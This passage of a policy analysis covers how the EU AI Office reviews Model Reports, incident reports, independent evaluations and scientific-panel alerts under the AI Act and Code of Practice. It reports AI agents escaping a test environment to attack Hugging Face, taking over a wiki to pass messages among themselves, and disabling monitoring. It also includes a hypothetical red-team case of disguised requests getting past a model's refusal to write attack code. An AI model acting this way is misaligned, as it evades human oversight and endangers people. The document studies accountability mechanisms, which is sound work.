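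From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report on the covered employees' disclosures he has reviewed. The report must be anonymised and aggregated, like the one from Cal OES, and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, so he may be able to disclose little more than a total.

Even that total would be incomplete, because it need not include complaints made only within a company or reports to the Attorney General from employees who are not covered. If the first report shows no disclosures, employees may have had nothing to report, been afraid to come forward, or told their managers instead.

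## AI Office review of Model Reports under the Code of Practice

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promise to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model they release. The report has to explain why the company considers the model's risks acceptable, and include the evidence. The AI Office should therefore already have much of the information about model testing that California's Attorney General had to subpoena from OpenAI. But the AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the public may see only a summary.

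### What a signatory sends, and when

A signatory first creates a Safety and Security Framework, similar to the one required under SB 53. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) says what it must contain. The company must divide each serious risk into tiers, usually levels of dangerous capability, and list the safeguards needed at each tier. It must also justify its method for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and describe any influence that governments or other outsiders have on its release decisions.

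The AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The company must finish its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The framework must also explain who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. One way to satisfy the Code is to ensure, among other things, that the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that these rules need more clarification than the related ones on resources and company culture, and offers a checklist. A clear allocation could help in a later dispute by identifying the people who should have known about a problem.

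Companies must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. The assessment must list any instances in which the company did not follow its framework and explain why. This record would have been useful evidence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the Code requires companies to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the assessment.

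The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company must:

- describe the model, how the company trained it and how people are likely to use it;
- justify in detail why its systemic risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- give all relevant test results, explain the tasks and scoring, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
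- describe the safeguards and security measures, including the safeguards' limitations;
- attach any available reports from independent evaluators, or explain why no such evaluator took part;
- outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office should have received much more information than OpenAI published about VulnLMP, the internal test behind its July claim about GPT-5.6 and hacking. This should include a description of how OpenAI conducted the test and some of the model's output, and the Office can ask for a larger sample.

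Companies can send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers they are acting in good faith. They must still promptly provide an interim version with their reasons for releasing the model and any information about major changes in the risks. The interim version need not include the test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

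Signatories must update a Model Report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its justification. New tools, unexpected abilities, and incidents or near misses could all require an update. If a signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, and then five business days to send the confirmed version to the AI Office.

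Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed or a more capable successor will arrive in less than a month. The rule may therefore have little effect when companies replace their models quickly. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra less than two months after it released GPT-5.6. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is a better reason for updating the GPT-5.6 report, since Sol took part in it and the Code specifically mentions incidents involving a model.

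The Code leaves a larger gap for models in internal use. It requires companies to manage risks during development, but the Model Report is due only at release. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. California has an advantage because Cal OES receives regular summaries about internal use.

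### What the AI Office's review means in law

Under the AI Act, a company can release a model without a licence. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable and can release the model on the same day it sends its report to the AI Office. If the AI Office does not comment on the report, the company cannot treat that silence as agreement, and the Office may still open an inquiry later.

AI Office staff can read a company's Model Report, ask questions, and request records of the company's main decisions. If the answers do not satisfy them, the Office can use its formal powers to demand information, evaluate the model, and seek corrective measures or a fine. Following the Code is not a complete defence, since the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act.

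It is also harder for outsiders to go to court because the Commission does not license models. If it did, a competitor or campaign group could at least ask the EU's courts to annul a licence. If the AI Office reads a weak Model Report and does nothing, it has made no comparable decision for them to challenge.

The AI Office may also have trouble reading every report closely. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

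### Who has signed, and why

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that signatories will benefit from "increased trust". According to Christoph, the Commission warns non-signatories in its guidelines to expect more requests for information and to provide more detailed answers.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the AI Act. It must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges these alternatives.

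The increased trust promised to signatories could make their claims harder to dispute, because a weak report from a trusted company may attract fewer questions. But signatories have also made specific commitments, and it is easier to establish that a company left out the five samples it promised than that it failed in a general duty to assess risk.

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which matters only to the few companies that provide models with systemic risk.

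Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. TechInformed reported that Meta had called the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path".

xAI announced that it would sign on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges that an xAI co-founder misrepresented a model the very next month to avoid testing that EU rules required. Whether or not Kim can prove this, his allegation illustrates a limit of the system. The AI Office would struggle to question a Model Report if the company had wrongly told it that the model did not need one.

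### A claim about biological weapons

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a company claims that its new model gives amateurs no serious help with biological weapons, that claim concerns the last of these risks.

The company first needs a threshold. For these four risks, the Code requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, but the company chooses where each tier begins. This company decides that a model reaches the dangerous tier if it at least doubles amateurs' success at a set of laboratory tasks, compared with internet search alone.

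It then runs a trial in which 200 volunteers attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills. Of the 100 volunteers with only internet search, 10 succeed, compared with 14 of the 100 who also have the model. The model has raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, which is below the threshold of 2.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests, failures of safeguards and later improvements in the model. The company sets its margin at 0.5, so it treats the tier as reached at a factor of 1.5. The model's factor of 1.4 is still below that, so the company judges the risk acceptable and releases the model.

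A reviewer should object that a margin of 0.5 is much too small for a trial with so few successes. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the factor runs from about 0.65 to 3, so the results are compatible with the model making no difference, but also with it tripling the success rate. The company could run a larger trial, or adopt the safeguards it would need if the model had reached the tier.

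The way the company counted refusals may also be a problem. The Code requires tests to get at least as much out of the model as realistic attackers could. If eight volunteers failed only because the model refused to answer, the trial may have underestimated what the model could do for someone who knew how to get round the refusals. Counting those eight as successes would raise the total from 14 to 22 and the factor to 2.2, above the threshold.

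OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, considers this defensible, but points out that it is a choice between two kinds of error. Counting refusals as successes may overstate a model's abilities, while counting them as failures may miss abilities the model has. For a risk as severe as biological weapons, overstating them is usually safer.

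Another objection is that a trial of the public version of a model may reveal little about the risks of giving vetted scientists a version with fewer safeguards, as companies sometimes do. GovAI found that evaluations have focused largely on standard releases and covered such trusted-access programmes less consistently.

The hardest disagreement would be about the threshold. A reviewer may think that even a 50 percent increase in amateurs' success is unacceptable. The Code requires the company to justify its threshold but does not define an adequate justification. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle such questions, because they depend partly on values. The AI Office can press the company for better reasons, but it has no official figure to enforce.

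These objections would be good reasons for the AI Office to ask for more evidence, though none of them would prove that the model is dangerous. An outside statistician could have raised the objection about the margin within minutes of seeing the results.

### Serious incident reports

Under the AI Act, a company whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for this based on the harm the model directly or indirectly caused.

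| Type of harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company knows, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

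These reports should be far more informative than those under SB 53. The initial report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's role, as far as the company knows them. The final report must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

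OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, so if the five-day deadline applied, its initial report was due by 26 July at the latest. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI did disclose the intrusion to the AI Office. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion but may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

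The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems, as MLex (2026) reported in September. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to a model it had never released.

The Code suggests that the attack should be reported, because signatories commit to reporting serious incidents along a model's "entire lifecycle", which includes development before release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month, also took part in the attack. It would be less clear whether an attack by an unreleased model acting alone should be reported, particularly if its developer never intended to sell the model.

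The other difficulty is that the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code sets a deadline for reporting them, but under its glossary the AI Act's definitions take priority. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the listed harms.

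OpenAI has reported a borderline case in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* found no demonstrated harm that would clearly put the incident under one of the Code's deadlines. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that the Commission had received a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on 5 September, so the filing date would help show whether it reported promptly.

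Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover. Public evidence like theirs can be useful because the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and research papers. Signatories must also tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents. If a company has read a researcher's good published evidence that its model caused a breach, it will find it hard to argue that it had no reasonable suspicion.

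### Independent evaluators

Independent evaluators have the best access of any outsiders under the Code. Signatories must have qualified external evaluators test a model before release unless one of two exemptions applies. The evaluators must receive adequate time, information and computing power, and where appropriate a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

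One exemption applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. A company that offered unattractive terms might get no applicants, so the AI Office has good reason to check the terms.

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exemption should rarely apply to a company's most capable new model. But a model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if the AI Office has never received a report on it.

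The European think tank interface described mandatory third-party assessment as arguably the most contentious measure in the negotiations over the Code. It supported the measure as essential to protecting Europeans, while industry representatives increasingly opposed it.

An evaluator must not depend financially on the company, but the Code does not limit how much of the evaluator's income may come from one client. The company also chooses the evaluator. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. This would not in itself break the Code, which requires qualified outside evaluators but does not give any particular institution a right to take part. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier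 AI companies.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of the model, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. They must also provide the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing applicants. This may be the most useful promise in the chapter for a university researcher with no existing relationship with the company.

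The Code also protects these evaluators in a way that SB 53 does not. If they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering the public, the company must not take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing the model or publishing their findings. Cutting off an evaluator's access because of an embarrassing paper would very probably count as retaliation. The company can delay publication for up to 30 business days after it learns of the findings, or longer in exceptional cases.

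The main weakness is enforcement. An evaluator who receives too little access, or loses it, has no clear right under the Code to make the company provide it. The evaluator would have to persuade the AI Office to act, and because the Code sets no minimum, the company could reply that the access was adequate.

### What the public can learn about the reports

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must give a high-level description of the risk assessment and safeguards, but the Code sets no deadline for publishing it. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

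SB 53 is stricter in this respect because it requires a transparency report by the time of release. Someone in the EU who wants to check a safety claim may therefore learn more from a document a company published for California than from its summary under the EU Code.

The 2026 evidence on the quality of Model Reports is mostly indirect because the full reports are not public. GovAI found that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. It also found limited visibility into how companies monitor and respond to new biological risks before and after release. Among other measures, it recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks.

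The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. The Code already requires companies to report on security and external evaluation and to monitor their models after release. The Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. That finding may not apply to their Model Reports, which the Code required them to send.

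Martino Lena identifies a more basic problem, which is that companies can present value judgements as technical findings. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. How much loss to accept is a value judgement, and a regulator might reasonably make it differently.

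The Code requires signatories to report information such as less readable reasoning if it materially changes the risks. Even an interim Model Report should include this information, so a signatory should not be able to postpone disclosing it until after release.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where developers must make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Each company would state what it decided at each point and why. This would make it easier to compare companies and notice unusual choices. Some companies would probably respond with standard paragraphs that reveal little, but reviewers could still use these to see where to ask for a better explanation.

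### The argument over confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and others involved in applying the law, to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code, and to safeguard public security and the purpose of investigations. The Code confirms that the AI Office will handle signatories' submissions in line with Article 78.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of where volunteers failed in a biological-weapons trial could help an attacker avoid the same mistakes. Model Reports also describe security measures and plans for future models, which would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services.

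Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Public admissions can later be used as evidence. California's lawsuit, for example, cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents could disable monitoring. If companies expected every Model Report to become public, their lawyers would probably remove many of the doubts and unfavourable results that the AI Office most needs to see.

But confidentiality leaves the small AI Office to find mistakes in Model Reports largely on its own. Outside biologists and statisticians cannot correct reports they have not read, the public cannot judge whether the Office asked sensible questions, and evaluators at other companies cannot learn from failed tests. These are serious drawbacks when the protected information is often harmless, such as the size of a trial or the uncertainty in its result.

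The case for secrecy justifies withholding dangerous methods and real trade secrets, but not whole reports. The AI Office could publish a register showing when each Model Report arrived, whether it was late, which independent evaluators took part and which exemptions the company used. The register need not reveal anything useful to an attacker, and outsiders would at least know where to direct their questions.

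### Requests for documents

Until there is such a register, outsiders can try the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001. Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in the EU, can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those it received from companies, without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases. After a refusal, the applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

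SB 53 gives applicants no equivalent right, since incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from California's public-records law. Applicants may still not get a Model Report, because the Commission can refuse access if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If disclosure would undermine public security, the Commission must refuse access regardless of the public interest.

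EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that certain kinds of file, including merger and cartel files, are confidential as a whole. If they applied a similar presumption to Model Reports, the Commission could refuse access without examining each page. Companies would have a fair argument for this presumption, because they submit the reports to a regulator that may later investigate them.

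An applicant could cite *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency* (2020), in which the Court of Justice upheld the agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report on a medicine against the manufacturer's wishes. The company had not shown specifically how disclosure would damage its commercial interests. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the agency had already authorised the medicine, had itself chosen to release the report and had removed some sensitive passages.

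A narrow request is more likely to succeed than one for a whole Model Report. The Commission must release the parts of a document that no exception covers, so an applicant could ask for the covering message for OpenAI's report on the German wiki, with everything except the date removed. A date seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret. Someone disputing a biological claim could ask only for the pages that name the independent evaluators or explain why the company used none.

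## Qualified alerts from the EU scientific panel

Outsiders who never see a Model Report may still find evidence that a model is unsafe. If the EU's scientific panel of 60 experts takes an interest in that evidence, it can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to use its powers over the developer, but it doesn't have to use them.

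### The two grounds for an alert

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" one of two things:

- **Risk:** a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- **Classification:** a general-purpose AI model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51.

To issue a qualified alert over a false safety claim, such as an untrue statement about a safeguard, the panel would have to connect the claim to a risk. California's ban on misleading safety statements, by contrast, does not require proof that the model is dangerous.

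The AI Act does not define a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The phrase suggests that the panel should be able to name the model, the harm and how it could happen, so a general worry that models are getting too good at hacking would not be enough. A problem confined to one company would probably not qualify either. But the harm need not reach every member state, and a threat to software that hospitals use in much of Europe would very likely count.

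The classification ground is for models that may have escaped the heaviest duties. It could suit an allegation like Devin Kim's against xAI. Outsiders can sometimes check the 10^25 threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trained on). For a model with 200 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13), or about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That should be enough to suspect that the model belongs in the class, but the method helps little if the company publishes neither number.

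The Commission's criteria for models below the threshold include the size of the training data and the number of registered users (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

"Reason to suspect" is a standard well short of proof, but an alert must still include a contact point for the provider, a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for sending it. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative, so an alert could include outsiders' findings.

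After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, but it has no duty to do so. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but it does not need the Board's approval. *Recital 163*, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital can only help to interpret an article, not override it.

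### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the AI Act establishes the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The European Commission selects up to 60 members after an open call, and they serve renewable two-year terms. It must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from those countries. Of the 60 experts on the Commission's list, 11 come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum.

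The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, hacking, developers' own security and measuring training compute.

The independence rules are stricter about present ties than past ones. The implementing regulation bars experts from working for, or having a contract with, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models "which could affect their independence". The call left out this qualification, so read literally it would have excluded anyone with a paid chatbot subscription. The regulation's wording is more sensible, but someone has to decide which contracts could affect an expert's independence.

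Experts must declare their other interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The form covers jobs, consultancy, advisory posts and research funding over the previous five years, as well as current investments above a certain value. It also covers funding for the expert's institution, so a professor must disclose if a developer paid for other research in the same laboratory. Experts must also declare relevant circumstances of close family members.

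A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which needs developers' cooperation to test their unreleased models. Excluding everyone with such experience would leave a panel that knew much less about how the companies work. Bias is a smaller risk in a vote of 60 people than in drafting an alert, where one person can decide what to emphasise. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns panel tasks, and it would be sensible not to let a former employee of a company lead the work on that company's models.

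The panel's independence from the Commission is a separate problem. Members may not take instructions from anyone, but the Commission appoints them and can dismiss those who break the independence or confidentiality rules. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's Secretariat. In August 2026 the Commission announced that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. He was still listed as a panel member in November. His two roles may usually be compatible, but they would be awkward if the panel had to vote on an alert about something the AI Office had missed.

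### From a draft to a decision

Any member can begin preparing an alert at any time, and the implementing regulation does not give the Commission a veto. For the panel's tasks in general, the Commission can appoint two contributors and a rapporteur who leads the work.

The panel can hold hearings to gather evidence for an alert. If at least three members request a hearing, the chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it. The list of participants and the conclusions must be public, so a hearing would give outsiders an unusually visible way to present their findings. It would be a poor choice, however, for evidence about a weakness that criminals could exploit before the company fixed it.

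An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 of the 60, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure could make a majority easier to reach by counting members who do not object by a deadline as agreeing, which is known as a silence procedure. However, the panel can adopt these rules only on a proposal from the Secretariat and with the Secretariat's agreement. Through the Secretariat, the AI Office therefore has some influence over how hard it is for the panel to send it an alert.

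The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it. The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. The two-week deadline applies only once the alert is complete, and an alert is incomplete while the Office waits for information it has requested. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can request more. If the Office acts, the Secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

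The regulation does not expressly require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for company information. The regulation also does not clearly require anyone to publish alerts. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and other sensitive material. An alert might count as an opinion, but the call for experts lists alerts separately. An outsider whose evidence led to an alert might therefore never learn that the alert existed.

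### Getting information from a developer

The panel cannot demand documents directly from a company, but under Article 91(3) of the AI Act it can ask the Commission to do so. The request must come from the rapporteur for a panel task, with the authorisation of at least a third of the members. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then weighs the need for the information against the protection of trade secrets.

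| | Request for a developer's information | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The rapporteur for a panel task | Any member |
| Support needed | 20 of 60 members | 31 of 60 members |
| What the panel must show | The information is necessary for the task | Reason to suspect a risk at Union level or a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| AI Office's deadline | Two weeks from a complete request | Two weeks from a complete alert |
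| If the AI Office declines | It must give the panel reasons | It closes the alert, with no express duty to give reasons |

An expert who starts an alert alone may be unable to use this procedure, because only a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat can make the request. She would have to persuade the Secretariat to appoint her or rely on public evidence and whatever outsiders sent her. The AI Office may already hold a Model Report containing the information she needs, but the implementing regulation does not give panel members automatic access to it.

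If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and contributors may see the company's documents, and only for a limited time. They must first explain how they will keep the documents secure. Restricting access reduces the risk of a leak, but up to 57 of the 60 experts would vote on the alert without having seen some of the most important evidence. The rapporteur could presumably describe it in general terms, though the regulation is unclear about how much she could pass on. The AI Office could approve a short summary for everyone who votes.

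The panel can send an alert before it has this information, because it needs only reason to suspect a risk. It will often be better to send the alert with the available evidence and suggest which records the AI Office should obtain.

### A failed safeguard, from the laboratory to the AI Office

Suppose a company releases a model in the EU and acknowledges that the model poses systemic risk. The company claims in the published summary of its Model Report that the model refuses to write code for attacking hospital equipment, even when users disguise their purpose. A university research group asks for such code 200 times, presenting each request as part of a maintenance exercise, and the model complies 130 times. The researchers tell the company, which thanks them but does not change the summary.

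The implementing regulation does not create a channel for outsiders to contact the panel. However, the Commission publishes the members' names and biographies, so the researchers can write to one who works on hacking, though she does not have to answer. They should send her the exact model version, the dates, the prompts, the complete answers and their scoring method so that she can easily check their results. If she can reproduce the failure with an ordinary account, she will not have to rely on their report of it.

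She decides to prepare an alert. The company already accepts that its model belongs in the class, so the classification ground is irrelevant and she needs to show a concrete risk. The 130 answers are good evidence that the safeguard is weak and that the summary is wrong. But the code may not work, or criminals may be able to get equally good code elsewhere.

She asks the researchers to try 20 of the programs on the same type of equipment in an isolated laboratory. Six of them disable it. The researchers then repeat the test with 20 programs from an older, freely available model, and none works. Hospitals in 19 member states use the equipment. She can now describe a specific danger at Union level, although the sample is small.

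In the alert, she gives the company's contact point, the test results and the sentence from the summary that the results contradict. She explains why working attack code could endanger patients in many countries, and why other people might wrongly rely on the company's assurance. She also includes the company's reply and the limitations of the tests. She suggests that the AI Office ask for the company's own tests of the safeguard and any records of real users making similar requests.

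The alert could easily fail even with more supporters than opponents. If 26 members support it, 9 oppose it and 25 do not vote, it falls five votes short. Some opponents may reasonably want a larger laboratory test, and others may think the researchers should take their findings to the company again.

Suppose the panel adopts the alert after a larger test and sends it on 1 March 2027. On 12 March the AI Office asks for the full laboratory records, which arrive on 26 March. If the alert is then complete, the Office has until 9 April, instead of 15 March, to decide.

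By then the company has changed the safeguard, and the model complies with only 4 of the original 200 requests. The AI Office could close the alert because the danger seems much smaller. Hospitals would be safer, but nobody would have established whether the company knew its claim was false or had repeated it in the full Model Report. The new safeguard might also fail against a different disguise. The Office would do better to ask for the company's test records before closing the alert, and to evaluate the model itself if the company's response was inadequate.

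The panel member must keep confidential information to herself, so she may be unable to tell the researchers what happened. They can still publish their own findings, ideally without the prompts that defeated the safeguard.

### The panel's first six months

The Commission originally planned to rely on alerts during the year before it gained full investigative powers, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It believed the AI Office could act on them from August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began.

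Nobody could send an alert for most of that year because the panel had no members. The Commission opened its search for experts in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), and applications closed in September. It did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), ten months after the duties began and only two months before the Commission could enforce them. The panel therefore could not have considered the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

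The panel had held its first meeting by early August. Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and the use of AI to improve AI.

The scientific panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and changes to their safety practices. Contributing questions may have been more useful than issuing an alert about the same incidents, because the Office already knew about them and the panel could help it ask better questions.

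By early December 2026, there was no public record of a qualified alert. Neither the Commission's panel page nor its account of the 23 November meeting mentioned one. The panel could still have sent one, since the Commission may not have to publish alerts. But the panel seemed to be at an early stage. At the November meeting, members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, and the AI Office invited them to suggest further topics.

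An alert about the summer's incidents could also have faced doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised these doubts again in October. Article 90 refers simply to a "general-purpose AI model", but a developer could still rely on the exemption for research and testing. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the panel could have reduced this problem by focusing on GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved.

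### How much weight an alert carries

The AI Office's freedom to ignore an alert is the most obvious weakness of the procedure, but leaving the decision with the Office is defensible. The Office may already be investigating the same problem, or have seen company records that resolve the panel's concern. Companies can also face large fines and restrictions, so an accountable public authority should decide when to begin a case.

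None of this justifies closing an alert without an explanation. The EU has a better arrangement for financial risks. When the European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for threats to the financial system, issues a recommendation, the recipient must act on it or justify not doing so. A similar rule for alerts would leave the AI Office in charge while forcing it to address the experts' reasons. The Office could reply to the panel confidentially and later publish a version without sensitive details.

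Even without such a rule, the AI Office would find it uncomfortable to dismiss a warning from at least 31 experts it had helped to choose. If the model later caused serious harm, the European Parliament or the European Ombudsman could ask when the Office had received the warning and how it had responded. But public pressure can work only if people know about the alert. The member states may not know either, because the Office must inform the AI Board about measures it takes after an alert but not about alerts it closes, though it must regularly report to the Board on the panel's requests for company information, including those it refuses.

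The panel's leaders have contact with the member states through the AI Board. In November, Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke to the Board about the panel's work, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Such meetings could make it harder for the AI Office to ignore the panel's concerns, though the chair would still have to respect confidentiality.

An alert can also help the AI Office justify evaluating a model. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate models for systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after an alert on the risk ground. The Commission could order such an evaluation without an alert, but a reasoned warning from independent scientists would give it a good answer to a company that complained of being singled out unfairly.

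The panel is much less suited to finding problems on its own. Most of its members work in academia and have other responsibilities. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who starts an alert alone would apparently do the work unpaid. This discourages the most valuable alerts, which are those about problems the Office has not noticed. The Commission could pay for the drafting once, say, ten members agreed that a possible alert deserved serious work.

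Testing developers' claims regularly would take more people and equipment than a part-time panel is likely to have. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations pointed out that the EU's most demanding AI duties rely on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it does, the panel will depend heavily on research groups like the one in the hospital example for evidence.

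## Complaints and confidential reports to the AI Office

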